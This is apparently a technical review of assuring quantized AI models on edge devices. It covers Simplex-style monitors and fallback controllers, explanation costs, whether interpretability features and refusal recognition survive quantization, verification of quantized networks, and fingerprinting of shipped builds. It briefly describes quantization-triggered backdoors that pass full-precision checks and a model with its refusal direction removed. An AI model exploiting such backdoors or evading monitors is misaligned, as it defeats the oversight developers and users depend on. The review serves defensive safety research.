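*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, October 2026) sets out a research agenda for putting large general-purpose models inside Simplex. The model may interpret the scene, reason and plan, but its control over the machine depends on a monitor. If a single action is unacceptable, a shield blocks or modifies it. If the assumptions behind the model's competence no longer hold, a verified controller takes over and, for example, brakes or makes a drone hover.

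*GURU* (2026) uses this arrangement at several levels of an engineering system. Learned agents make proposals, conventional validated programs are the trusted alternative, and a rules engine chooses between them.

In Zheng and colleagues' scheme, the monitor reads a symbolic world model, an explicit list of objects and their relations, such as "pedestrian, 12 metres ahead". This makes many safety rules easy to state and check. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that if perception leaves the pedestrian off the list, the reasoning that follows can be formally correct but still wrong about what is on the street. They also warn that some verified properties take too long to check during operation, and that alarm thresholds chosen by testing provide evidence but not guarantees.

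The agenda doesn't include a test of the complete scheme. Its weakest point is the second premise, because foundation models help build the list that the monitor relies on. Bansal and colleagues' lidar program is much less capable, but it can detect an obstacle without the network.

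## Explaining and inspecting compressed models

A fallback controller can keep a robot safe even if nobody understands the network it replaces, but engineers need to understand that network to find out why it failed. Interpretability tools can help, but they may require too much compute to run on an edge device, and what researchers learned from the parent model may not hold for the compressed one.

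### What heatmaps cost

Many explanations of image classifiers are heatmaps, which mark the parts of the image that count most towards the answer. The cheapest method is class activation mapping (CAM). The last convolutional layer of an image network produces a stack of small grids called feature maps, each of which responds to some visual pattern. Many networks then average each map and multiply the average by a learned weight for each class. CAM uses the same weights but skips the averaging:

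heatmap = w₁ × A₁ + w₂ × A₂ + …

Here A₁ is the first feature map and w₁ is its weight for the class. If a map that responds to spokes has a value of 3 in the bottom-left corner and a weight of 0.8 for "bicycle", it adds 2.4 to that corner of the heatmap.

Grad-CAM also works on networks with a different final step. It gets each feature map's weight from gradients, which measure how much the class score would change if the map's values rose slightly, and then sets negative values in the heatmap to zero. Gradients require a backward pass, but the software that runs networks on microcontrollers usually supports only forward passes. However, if a network ends with averaging and a single set of weights, the gradient at each position is the CAM weight divided by the number of positions. Grad-CAM then gives the same map as CAM, apart from scale and negative values, so a developer who chooses such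 a network doesn't need gradients.

LIME needs no access to the network's internals. To explain an answer about an image, it hides random combinations of patches, runs the network on each altered copy, and fits a simple linear formula that estimates how much each patch contributed. LIME also works on tables of numbers. *An Explainable Attention-Enhanced Deep Learning Model for Memory-Forensic Malware Detection* used 1,000 altered copies per explanation. If the network takes 60 ms per run, 1,000 runs take 60 seconds and use 1,000 times the energy of one ordinary answer.

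SHAP, a related method, estimates the contribution of each input by comparing answers with and without that input. *Intelligent defense at the edge*, a 2026 survey of intrusion detectors for connected devices, estimates that SHAP and LIME typically take 10 to 100 runs, or 0.6 to 6 seconds on the same chip. It found no detector that explains its alerts on the device in real time.

Most published timings come from hardware much faster than edge devices. *XAI-on-RAN* (2025) explained the output of a mobile-network controller that has to respond within 10 ms. *Interpretable breast cancer classification using CNNs on mammographic images* (2024) compared Grad-CAM with LIME, and *An Explainable AI-Based Deep Learning Framework with Spatial and Multi-Head Attention* timed Grad-CAM on a neural network that inspects tyres.

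| Task | Explanation method | Time for the answer | Extra time for the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile network, GPU | Attention weights | 5 ms | 0.6 ms |
| | Gradients, five steps | 5 ms | 2.8 ms |
| | SHAP, 16 samples | 5 ms | about 15 ms |
| Tyre inspection, laptop | Grad-CAM | 63 ms | 268 ms |
| Mammograms | Grad-CAM | not given | 0.29 s |
| | LIME | not given | 50.5 s |

Only the attention and gradient methods met the 10 ms deadline. The tyre figures make Grad-CAM look slower than it is, because the network ran on the laptop's graphics processor while Grad-CAM ran on the slower main processor. LIME's running time varies widely with the network and the hardware. It took about one second per image in *A Comparative Analysis of Explainable AI (XAI) Techniques*.

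Measurements on embedded hardware are scarce. *ExLightNet*, an 8-bit intrusion detector, took 1.82 ms per decision on a Raspberry Pi 4, but its developers did not compute explanations on that device. At that speed, the 1,000 model runs for a LIME explanation would take about 1.8 seconds, which would be acceptable for an alert that a person reads later. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Rotating Machinery Fault Diagnosis*, a 2026 review, found that only a small share of models had been measured on real microcontrollers or industrial edge devices.

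In *Human-Centered Explainable AI for TinyML Edge Devices*, Dehghani, Thakker and colleagues (2026) made a theoretical estimate of what would fit on a Cortex-M7 microcontroller with 512 KB of memory. The system software and a skin-lesion classifier would leave 184 KB free. CAM needs 27.6 KB, so it fits, but they list Grad-CAM as suitable only for a larger computer. The 27.6 KB is exactly the size of the classifier's last feature maps at 8 bits, which the network has to compute anyway. CAM adds about 28,000 multiplications to the network's roughly 56 million.

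Dehghani and colleagues reserve 200 KB for the classifier, which is probably too little, because at 8 bits the input image and the first layer's output together take about 350 KB. CAM should still fit, because that memory is free again by the time the network reaches its last layer. They timed the methods on a machine faster than the chip, so the delay on the chip is unknown. The classifier was right only 67% of the time, about the same as always guessing the most common type of lesion in this dataset, so its heatmaps may not help a doctor much.

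### What sparse autoencoders cost

Heatmaps show which parts of an input influenced a network's output, but not which features the network detected there. A sparse autoencoder can show in more detail what a language model represents. Its encoder turns one layer's activations into a much longer list of features, most of them zero for any given token, and its decoder rebuilds the activations from that list. Researchers label features by reading the texts that activate them. They often call the encoder and decoder together a dictionary.

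Gemma-2-2B, a Google model small enough for a phone, has 2,304 activations per token at each layer. A dictionary with 16,384 features needs 2,304 × 16,384 weights for the encoder and as many for the decoder, about 75 million in total. One dictionary for each of the model's 26 layers adds almost 2 billion weights to the model's 2.6 billion.

These dictionaries would also slow the model down. With a memory bandwidth of 60 GB/s, reading the 4-bit model takes about 22 ms per token. Reading all 26 encoders at 16 bits would add another 33 ms, even without the decoders. But a developer who wants to monitor ten known features needs only the ten matching rows of one encoder, or about 46 KB. These rows work much like probes, and they are useful only if the features still mean the same thing in the compressed model.

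### Explaining logged data offline

Engineers looking for the cause of a failure can generate an explanation after the device has acted. The device can save the input, the answer and the model version, and a larger computer can later run the same compressed model on the saved input. Grad-CAM, LIME, SHAP and full dictionaries can all work this way.

*Scalable Explainability-as-a-Service (XaaS) for Edge AI Systems* (2026) decides where to produce an explanation by comparing costs:

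cost = α × computing time + β × communication time

The weights α and β depend on the developer's priorities, such as whether delay or battery life matters more. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is 150 KB and takes at least 0.6 seconds to send over a 2-megabit-per-second Bluetooth link. That is a hundredth of the 60 seconds LIME would need on the microcontroller, so sending the image is usually better when there is a connection.

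A device can save further energy by logging only inputs that caused an alarm or a low-confidence answer. This rule misses confident mistakes, so the log should also include some inputs chosen at random. Logged inputs can be private, so a phone could keep the log until its owner agrees to share it, or run the analysis itself overnight while it charges.

### Whether features survive quantization

A developer may hope to save work by using a public dictionary for the full-precision model. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, tested whether such a dictionary still fits after rounding. The test used Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-70M, and worked like this:

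1. The full-precision and quantized models read the same text, which was 500,000 tokens long for Gemma.
2. The same unchanged dictionary converted the activations of both models into features. For Gemma, it read layer 12.
3. For each feature, Duan calculated the correlation between its activations in the two models, where 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly. Only features active on more than 0.1% of tokens counted, which left 7,144 of Gemma's 16,384.
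4. A feature survived if its correlation was above 0.9. Duan called it damaged if the correlation was below 0.5, and degraded if it was in between.

| Bits per weight | Gemma: change in perplexity | Gemma: survived | Gemma: degraded | Gemma: damaged | Pythia: survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% | 98.3% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% | 86.3% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% | 62.4% |
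| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% | 38.0% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% | 14.5% |

At 7 bits, Gemma's perplexity improved even though almost a fifth of its features had degraded. In a second test that gave the model more context, perplexity also improved at 6 bits, where only half the features survived.

Features with weak activations were the most vulnerable. At 6 bits, only 5% of the features in Gemma's lowest quartile of peak activation survived, compared with 92% in the highest quartile. One likely reason is that Gemma's dictionary sets activations below a threshold to zero. If the threshold is 1.0, an error of 0.15 can switch off a feature with an activation of 1.1 but hardly affects one with an activation of 20. A developer can therefore use the full-precision model to predict which features are likely to survive. Removing about 16% of the weights, instead of rounding them,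 damaged mostly the same features.

Duan used plain round-to-nearest quantization, not GPTQ or AWQ, and perplexity rose 46% at 4 bits. It normally rises far less in a well-made 4-bit file. Liu and colleagues, for example, measured a rise of about 8% for Llama 3 8B. The 12% survival rate is therefore probably too low for the 4-bit files people actually use, but nobody has measured the rate for those files in this way.

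The perplexity results are also odd. Full-precision Gemma had a perplexity of 459 in the main test and 46 in the second, while models of this size usually score below 20 on this text. A missing start-of-text marker may be the cause, since Gemma models predict poorly without one. The improvement at 7 bits appeared in five different samples of text, but it may not occur in a model that is running normally.

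The survival rate also depends on the cutoff. For Pythia at 6 bits, 80% of features survive with a cutoff of 0.8 and 44% with a cutoff of 0.95. A high correlation doesn't guarantee that an alarm based on the feature will still work. If quantization halves a feature's activation on every token, the correlation is still 1, but the feature may never reach the old alarm threshold. Duan did not test whether suppressing or amplifying the changed features still affects the model's behaviour as it did before quantization.

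### Whether heatmaps survive quantization

*Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman, 2026) compared the heatmaps of five image networks before and after quantization. The networks had to distinguish pizza from steak, or motorbikes from bicycles. The table gives the average correlation between the heatmaps of the full-precision and quantized networks.

| Network | Grad-CAM, 8-bit | Grad-CAM, 4-bit | LIME, 8-bit | LIME, 4-bit |
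|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| VGG19 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| ResNet18 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

Rabbi and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as marginal, so measuring accuracy alone would not reveal these changes. They recommend DenseNet161 where explanations matter, but its roughly 29 million weights are far too many for a microcontroller. The two networks with the least stable heatmaps are the smallest and the best suited to edge devices.

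They also measured how much the two heatmaps' most important fifths of the image overlapped. The score is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. Two randomly chosen fifths would share 4% of the image and cover 36%, for a score of 0.11. EfficientNet-B0's LIME maps scored 0.14 at 8 bits, barely better than chance.

### Changed reasoning or an unstable method

A different heatmap after quantization doesn't prove that the network now relies on different parts of the image, because LIME chooses the patches to hide at random. In the mammogram study, its maps differed substantially between runs on the same image and network. Rabbi and colleagues don't report a second LIME run on the full-precision networks. If two such runs on EfficientNet-B0 also had a correlation of about 0.23, LIME's randomness would explain the difference, not quantization.

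DenseNet161's correlation of 0.99 shows that LIME can give nearly the same map twice, but chance may matter more for EfficientNet-B0. If hiding patches barely changes a network's answer, LIME's estimates of their contributions are mostly noise.

Grad-CAM involves no random sampling, so any change in its maps after compression must come from the network, though the change can still be trivial. Dehghani and colleagues left the network unchanged but shifted images by up to six pixels and added faint noise. The new CAM maps had a structural similarity of 0.82 to the originals, where 1 means identical. In Rabbi and colleagues' study, 8-bit quantization gave Grad-CAM similarities of 0.80 for MobileNetV2 and 0.64 for EfficientNet-B0. The comparison is rough because the networks and images differ, but it suggests that quantization changed MobileNetV2's maps about as much as a slight camera movement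 would, and EfficientNet-B0's maps more.

A stable map can still fail to identify the regions that influence the answer. When Dehghani and colleagues shrank CAM's map to a single cell, its stability score was a perfect 1.00, but its score for identifying those regions fell from 0.94 to 0.05.

A better test is to change the image and see how the network responds. Rabbi and colleagues covered the regions that each heatmap ranked highest and measured how fast the network's confidence fell. They also started with a blurred image and restored those regions first. If the heatmap has found the right regions, average confidence should be much higher in the second test than in the first. For EfficientNet-B0 with Grad-CAM, the difference was 0.24 at full precision, 0.31 at 8 bits and 0.29 at 4 bits. The compressed networks' heatmaps therefore identified influential regions at least as well as the full-precision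 network's.

This result has two possible explanations. The quantized network may rely on different parts of the image, or both networks may use the same parts while their heatmaps emphasise different ones. For example, a bicycle's wheel and frame may each be enough to recognise it, and a small rounding error could shift the brightest spot from one to the other. To test this, a developer could cover the regions highlighted in the original network's heatmap and measure how much confidence the quantized network loses. If it loses as much as it does when the developer covers the regions from its own heatmap, it still uses the same evidence.

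The heatmaps differed most on images that only the full-precision network classified correctly. On the food images, the average Grad-CAM correlations at 8 bits ranged from −0.63 to −0.05 across the networks. Rabbi and colleagues conclude that the quantized networks relied on different regions. But if each map explains its own network's answer, one shows evidence for pizza and the other evidence for steak. With only two classes, evidence for one is usually evidence against the other, so negative correlations could appear even if the reasoning had hardly changed. Comparing maps of the same class from both networks would avoid this problem.

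### Neuron counts and self-explanations

Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, found no drastic change inside quantized language models. They tested 4-bit and 8-bit versions of six models with about 3 to 7 billion weights. Quantization barely changed the share of dead neurons, whose activations stay close to zero on all the test data. In the first layer of OPT-6.7B, the share was 23.35% at 16 bits and 23.43% at 4 bits.

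They also used a set of yes-or-no questions to count influential neurons in the first, middle and last layers of five models. Phi-2's count rose from 966 at 16 bits to 1,104 at 4 bits, while Mistral 7B's fell from 1,487 to 1,113. Llama 2 7B had 1,280 at 16 bits and 1,279 at 8 bits, but these weren't necessarily the same neurons. Its first-layer count fell from 66 to 52, and small increases in the other two layers offset nearly all of that drop. These results don't contradict Duan's, since a model could keep the same number of active features while many of them change.

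In some cases, behaviour also changed more than the overall conclusion suggests. The 4-bit version of Llama 2 7B lost 14% of accuracy at recognising toxic comments, and the 8-bit version of Phi-2 lost 17% at judging film reviews.

A language model can also explain its answers in words, which requires no gradients or dictionary. On the example phone, a 100-token explanation takes at least 7 seconds. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) compared such explanations from six models with 7 to 72 billion weights. Quantization typically lowered the explanations' quality by up to 4.4% and their faithfulness by up to 3.9%. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects the model's real reasons. One test of it added a bias towards a particular answer to the prompt and counted an explanation as unfaithful if it did not reflect this bias.

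In a study with 48 participants, the loss of quality showed more clearly in people's ratings than in those of a language model used as a judge. The participants' ratings of trustworthiness and coherence fell by up to 8.5%. An explanation can also sound convincing without being faithful, whatever the model's numerical precision.

### Whether quantized models still recognise danger

Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Alarm*, looked for signs that a model recognises a harmful request before it starts to answer. They used the Jacobian lens, a recent method that translates a layer's activations into words the model might be about to use. The protocol has four steps:

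1. The model reads a prompt, and the program records the activations at the last position before the answer.
2. At each layer, the lens lists the 100 words that fit the activations best.
3. The program counts how many of these words relate to refusal, risk or illegality, and adds up the counts from all layers.
4. It compares 313 harmful prompts with 320 harmless ones that sound alarming. The recognition score is the AUROC for telling the two groups apart by this count, so 0.5 means no recognition and 1 means perfect recognition.

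The test needs only one pass per prompt and no judge model. The table compares the recognition scores with the share of harmful prompts that received a harmful answer. The last model is a version of Qwen3-4B with its refusal direction deliberately removed.

| Model | Recognition, 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | Harmful answers, 16-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.975 | 0.976 | 0.975 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
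| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 | 0.980 | 0.973 | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.969 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 | 0.896 | 0.854 | 20.4% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-SafeRL-4B | 0.976 | 0.977 | 0.979 | 34.5% | 32.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, refusal removed | 0.593 | 0.604 | 0.679 | 90.4% | 87.5% |

Recognition hardly changed at 8 bits. At 4 bits it fell noticeably only in Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model. Words related to compliance also became relatively more common on harmful prompts in three of the Qwen models at 4 bits. Prosvirnin and colleagues call this shift the main vulnerability of quantized models, but their behavioural test doesn't support this, because none of the three gave more harmful answers at 4 bits than at 16. The shift could be an early warning of failures under stronger attacks, but they did not test this.

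Recognising danger also doesn't guarantee a safe answer. Qwen3-SafeRL-4B had one of the highest recognition scores but apparently gave harmful answers to a third of the prompts. The grader may have misclassified some of these answers, since the model's typical response is a warning that the request is illegal followed by an alternative, which could be mistaken for harmful help.

These results look much more reassuring than Duan's, but the two studies measured different things. Duan kept one dictionary fixed, while Prosvirnin and colleagues recalculated the lens for each precision. Their 4-bit format also gives each small block of weights its own scale, which reduces rounding errors. They also summed over many words and all layers, so errors in individual words could cancel out. A model may therefore still distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones after many of its individual features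 have changed. Kadadekar's finding that the refusal direction barely turned under AWQ and GPTQ is consistent with this.

Training a new dictionary on the compressed model would avoid the mismatch. But Duan cites research showing that two dictionaries trained on the same data with different random seeds learn substantially different features, so researchers would have to label the new dictionary's features from scratch. If a monitor needs only a few features, checking them directly takes less work. The developer can run both models on the same harmful and harmless prompts, reset the alarm thresholds for the compressed model, and suppress each feature to see whether the model's behaviour still changes.

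## Testing the build that is shipped

Developers often test a model at full precision and then ship a compressed version. What users run is the shipped build, meaning the exact compressed file together with the settings and software that run it. Treating the earlier tests as evidence about that build takes an argument like this:

1. The full-precision model has some property, such as refusing 95% of harmful requests.
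2. Compression preserves that property.
3. Therefore the shipped build has it too.

The second premise needs its own evidence, and it may hold for one property but not another. Minitron's depth version kept Llama's score on a knowledge test but lost more than half of its refusals. Mathematical proofs depend on the same premise, since a proof about one network may not hold for the version on the device.

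### When test results carry over

If two builds give identical outputs, test results for one hold for the other. Small integer-only networks can give identical outputs on different processors. *SNN-MLIR* (2026) ran the same 8-bit network on a desktop processor and an embedded one. Compared with full precision, rounding changed the same 83 of 20,000 output values on both. A developer could therefore test the 8-bit version on the desktop and apply the results to the embedded chip, but could not assume that results from the full-precision version hold for the 8-bit one.

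Checking for such a match takes little work. *Does synthetic pre-training pay off on a microcontroller?* (2026) measured accuracy on a larger computer and speed on two microcontrollers, so it had to confirm that all three produced the same outputs. On 20 photographs, the first microcontroller's six outputs had to equal those of the reference software exactly, and the second microcontroller's outputs then had to equal the first's. The study also counted outputs at −128 or 127, the limits of an 8-bit integer, because two different calculations can both reach a limit and match by accident. The larger computer's default software did not reproduce the reference outputs, even though it ran the same file.

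Exact matches are harder to get with language models. According to *The Integer Alibi* (2026), the outputs of an INT8 language model can diverge when only the multiplication kernel changes. Integer sums are the same in any order, but these models typically also use fractional scaling factors, and the rounding in those calculations can depend on the kernel. A test report should therefore name the software version as well as the model file.

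### How rounding can undo a proof

Formal verification proves that a network has a property for every input in a given range, which testing can't do when there are too many inputs to try. The property is often robustness, meaning that changing the input by less than a set amount doesn't change the answer. Many verification tools analyse an ideal network that calculates with exact real numbers. *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, 2020) showed that a proof of robustness for the ideal network may not hold for its quantized version, and that adding bits can make a robust network vulnerable again.

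One of their examples is 5/16, which rounds up or down depending on the precision. Suppose a car's network computes 5/16 as a sign of an obstacle, multiplies it by 16, and brakes if the result is above 4.5. The network stores numbers in steps of 1/2 with one fractional bit, 1/4 with two, and 1/8 with three.

| Precision | 5/16 becomes | Multiplied by 16 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.3125 | 5 | brake |
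| 3 fractional bits | 0.375 | 6 | brake |
| 2 fractional bits | 0.25 | 4 | drive on |
| 1 fractional bit | 0.5 | 8 | brake |

A proof would correctly show that the exact network brakes, and a test would correctly show that the coarsest version does too, but the version with two fractional bits would still hit the obstacle.

Giacobbe and colleagues then measured how often this happens in a network of 890 neurons that reads handwritten digits. For 244 images, they determined whether changing each pixel by one or two brightness levels could alter the answer. The table shows how often the result differed between the ideal and quantized networks.

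| Bits | Only the ideal network was robust | Only the quantized network was robust |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25.0% | 3.3% |
| 7 | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| 8 | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| 9 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The 6-bit figure probably reflects a general loss of accuracy, since that network also misclassified 26.6% of the unaltered images. The 7-bit result is more worrying because accuracy fell by only 2.9 percentage points, yet the proof of robustness did not carry over for 6.6% of images. Some images were also safe from attack at 7 bits and vulnerable at 9 and 10.

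A second network predicted students' maths scores. Giacobbe and colleagues calculated the largest possible difference between its predictions for two students who differed only in gender. This maximum was 15 points at 10 bits and 22 points at 6 bits, while the average prediction error stayed between 4.1 and 4.6 points.

### How large a quantized network can be verified

The direct solution is to verify the quantized network itself, but this is slow. Giacobbe and colleagues needed a median of 18 minutes per image at 6 bits and almost 9 hours at 10 bits. With a larger network of 2,238 neurons, they could verify the 6-bit version, but at 7 bits and above every image exceeded the 16-hour limit.

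*Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (2023) handled larger networks, quantized with the widely used PyTorch software. The largest had two hidden layers of 512 neurons each, or about 670,000 weights. When an attack could change each pixel by up to 4 brightness levels, the verification tool proved 88% of the test images safe from such attacks. At 8 levels, it proved only 16% safe and left 82% unresolved after 30 minutes each.

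The annual competition for verification tools now includes larger quantized networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists three traffic-sign networks with 0.9 to 1.8 million weights, nearly all of them stored in a single bit. The tools may not be able to solve problems of this size. A language model with 8 billion weights is about 4,500 times larger than the largest of these networks. Exact verification may be practical for some microcontroller networks, but not for a phone assistant.

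*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) concludes that quantizing a network doesn't make it easier to verify. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) had already proved that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard, which is believed to be harder than the NP-complete problem of verifying ideal ones. These results concern the worst case, so a particular quantized network may still be feasible to verify.

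Another option is to verify the ideal network and then bound the error that quantization adds. Suppose a proof shows that the correct answer always leads the others by at least 6 points. If quantization changes each score by at most 2 points, it can reduce the lead by at most 4, so the answer stays the same. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) calculates such bounds by passing a range of inputs through both networks as a geometric shape and subtracting the results.

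Debbas and colleagues tested the method on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons. When each input could vary by 0.012, the possible error had an average range of 1.4, and the calculation took about 0.1 seconds. When the inputs could vary by 0.102, the average range grew to 706. They don't compare these ranges with how far each network's top answer leads the others, so it is unclear whether even the narrower range could settle which answer a network would choose. A less rigorous option is SimCert, which *When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (2026) describes as giving a probabilistic certificate that a compressed network behaves like the original.

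Even a proof that uses the right weights can fail if it ignores how the device adds numbers. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, but 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1, because the computer rounds after each step. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that a tool can correctly bound the ideal network's output and still be wrong about the output on the device. The paper suggests that fixed-point arithmetic, which many microcontrollers use, could avoid the problem because its rounding error has a known limit.

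Some tools analyse the floating-point program itself. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), such tools solved fewer than 10% of the problems that involved a whole network.

### Three proposals for testing language models

Since nobody can verify a whole language model, developers have to rely on tests. Ferrara makes three proposals, based on his finding that quantized models passed short safety tests but often produced stereotypes in longer answers:

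- **Name the build.** An evaluation should state the precision and configuration of the model it tested.
- **Include open-ended generation.** Multiple-choice questions and direct harmful requests don't show what a model writes in a long answer.
- **Test several languages.** A model can pass in English and fail in another language.

The first proposal takes almost no effort, but a label such as "4-bit" is not precise enough, as Ferrara's mislabelled "3-bit" files show. He writes that labels understate compression by a factor of 3 to 14, but those factors seem to measure how much each build was compressed from 16 bits. A report could avoid the confusion by giving the average number of bits per weight, the quantization method and a checksum (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file).

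The other two proposals take more work, because open-ended answers need a judge and the full-precision model has to be run on the same test for comparison.

### Whether a cheap screen can replace full tests

One objection is that there are too many builds to test. A developer with four file formats, five phone models and eight languages has 160 combinations. A phone generating 10 tokens a second needs about 5.6 hours to produce 1,000 test answers of 200 tokens each for one combination, or about 37 days for all 160.

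The developer can avoid most of this work if the phones' answers match those from a fast computer. It can test the four files in eight languages on the computer, which takes 32 runs, and then compare a small sample of answers from each phone with the computer's. Small differences in wording are acceptable, but a phone needs a full test if it answers requests that the computer refused.

A screen that takes little compute could also pick out the files most likely to have lost safety behaviour. Kadadekar's screen, based on the wording of refusals, is one candidate, but he has tested it only on the files he used to build it.

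Testing fewer prompts would still catch large losses. If a model's refusal rate falls from 90% to 60%, 100 prompts per model make the drop obvious. But a drop from 90% to 87% is smaller than the typical sampling error at that size, which is about 4.5 points if each model gets a separate random sample. Reducing that error to 1 point takes about 2,000 prompts per model.

A screen can also measure the wrong behaviour. One based on refusals would have passed Ferrara's most heavily compressed models, even though they had become much less likely to challenge a stereotype. Screens are useful for rejecting bad builds early and deciding which to test first, but passing one is weak evidence that a build is safe.

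Deliberate tampering is another reason to test the final file. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can prepare a model that passes checks at full precision and misbehaves only after it is quantized.

### Who is responsible for a compressed model

Ferrara points out that rules such as the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 increasingly depend on model evaluations, but neither law mentions quantization. SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one, but does not specify whether quantization counts as a substantial modification.

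Most models that fit on a phone fall outside the strictest rules. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice covers models with systemic risk, which the AI Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 15 trillion tokens took about 7 × 10²³ operations, using the usual estimate of six operations per weight for each token.

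Responsibility is less clear when a third party quantizes an open-weight model. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Quantization with GPTQ, which can take only minutes, would fall far below that threshold. The original developer may have evaluated only the full-precision model. A company that sells a high-risk AI system under its own name is responsible for the whole system, including any compressed model inside it, but there may be no one with a clear duty to test a 4-bit model posted for free on a public website.

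ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI safety in road vehicles, calls for a safety argument supported by evidence. Tests of a full-precision network could support that argument only if the manufacturer also showed that the relevant results hold for the compressed network in the car.

### Checking which precision is running

A test report is of little use if the device runs a different build. A checksum can confirm which file is on the device, but not that the device is using it. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, developed a way to check the computation itself, using activation fingerprints:

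1. While the model writes an answer, the company running it condenses the activations for each token into a few numbers, using a random projection that the checker can repeat. These numbers are the fingerprint.
2. The checker receives the fingerprint along with the prompt and the answer, and runs a trusted copy of the model on the same text. It can process all the tokens in one pass because the answer already exists.
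3. The checker calculates its own fingerprint and compares the two. Different processors cause small differences, while a different precision causes larger ones.

The method needed only two output tokens to distinguish a 4-bit model from the expected one almost perfectly (AUROC above 0.999). A second method, which needs no fingerprint, compares the model's output with that of a trusted copy run with the same random seed. The two outputs should be nearly the same, and 300 tokens are enough to detect 4-bit quantization.

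Karvonen and colleagues designed these methods for cloud services, which send every answer over a network. An offline phone sends nothing, so a checker has nothing to examine until the phone reconnects. The phone could store fingerprints and upload them later, but the checker would also need the prompts and answers, which may be private.

A phone maker could instead have each phone answer a fixed set of public test prompts. This would reveal an honest mistake, such as an update that installed the wrong file, but it would not stop someone who controls the phone from running the approved model only during the test.

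The checker also needs a measure of how much variation is normal. When Karvonen and colleagues tested the word-based method with one model on two types of data-centre GPU, differences between the GPUs made a small change in sampling temperature harder to detect. Phones use a wider range of processors, so a phone maker would probably have to measure the normal variation on each type. The trusted copy would also have to be the approved 4-bit build, since a full-precision copy would trigger an alarm on every correctly working phone.
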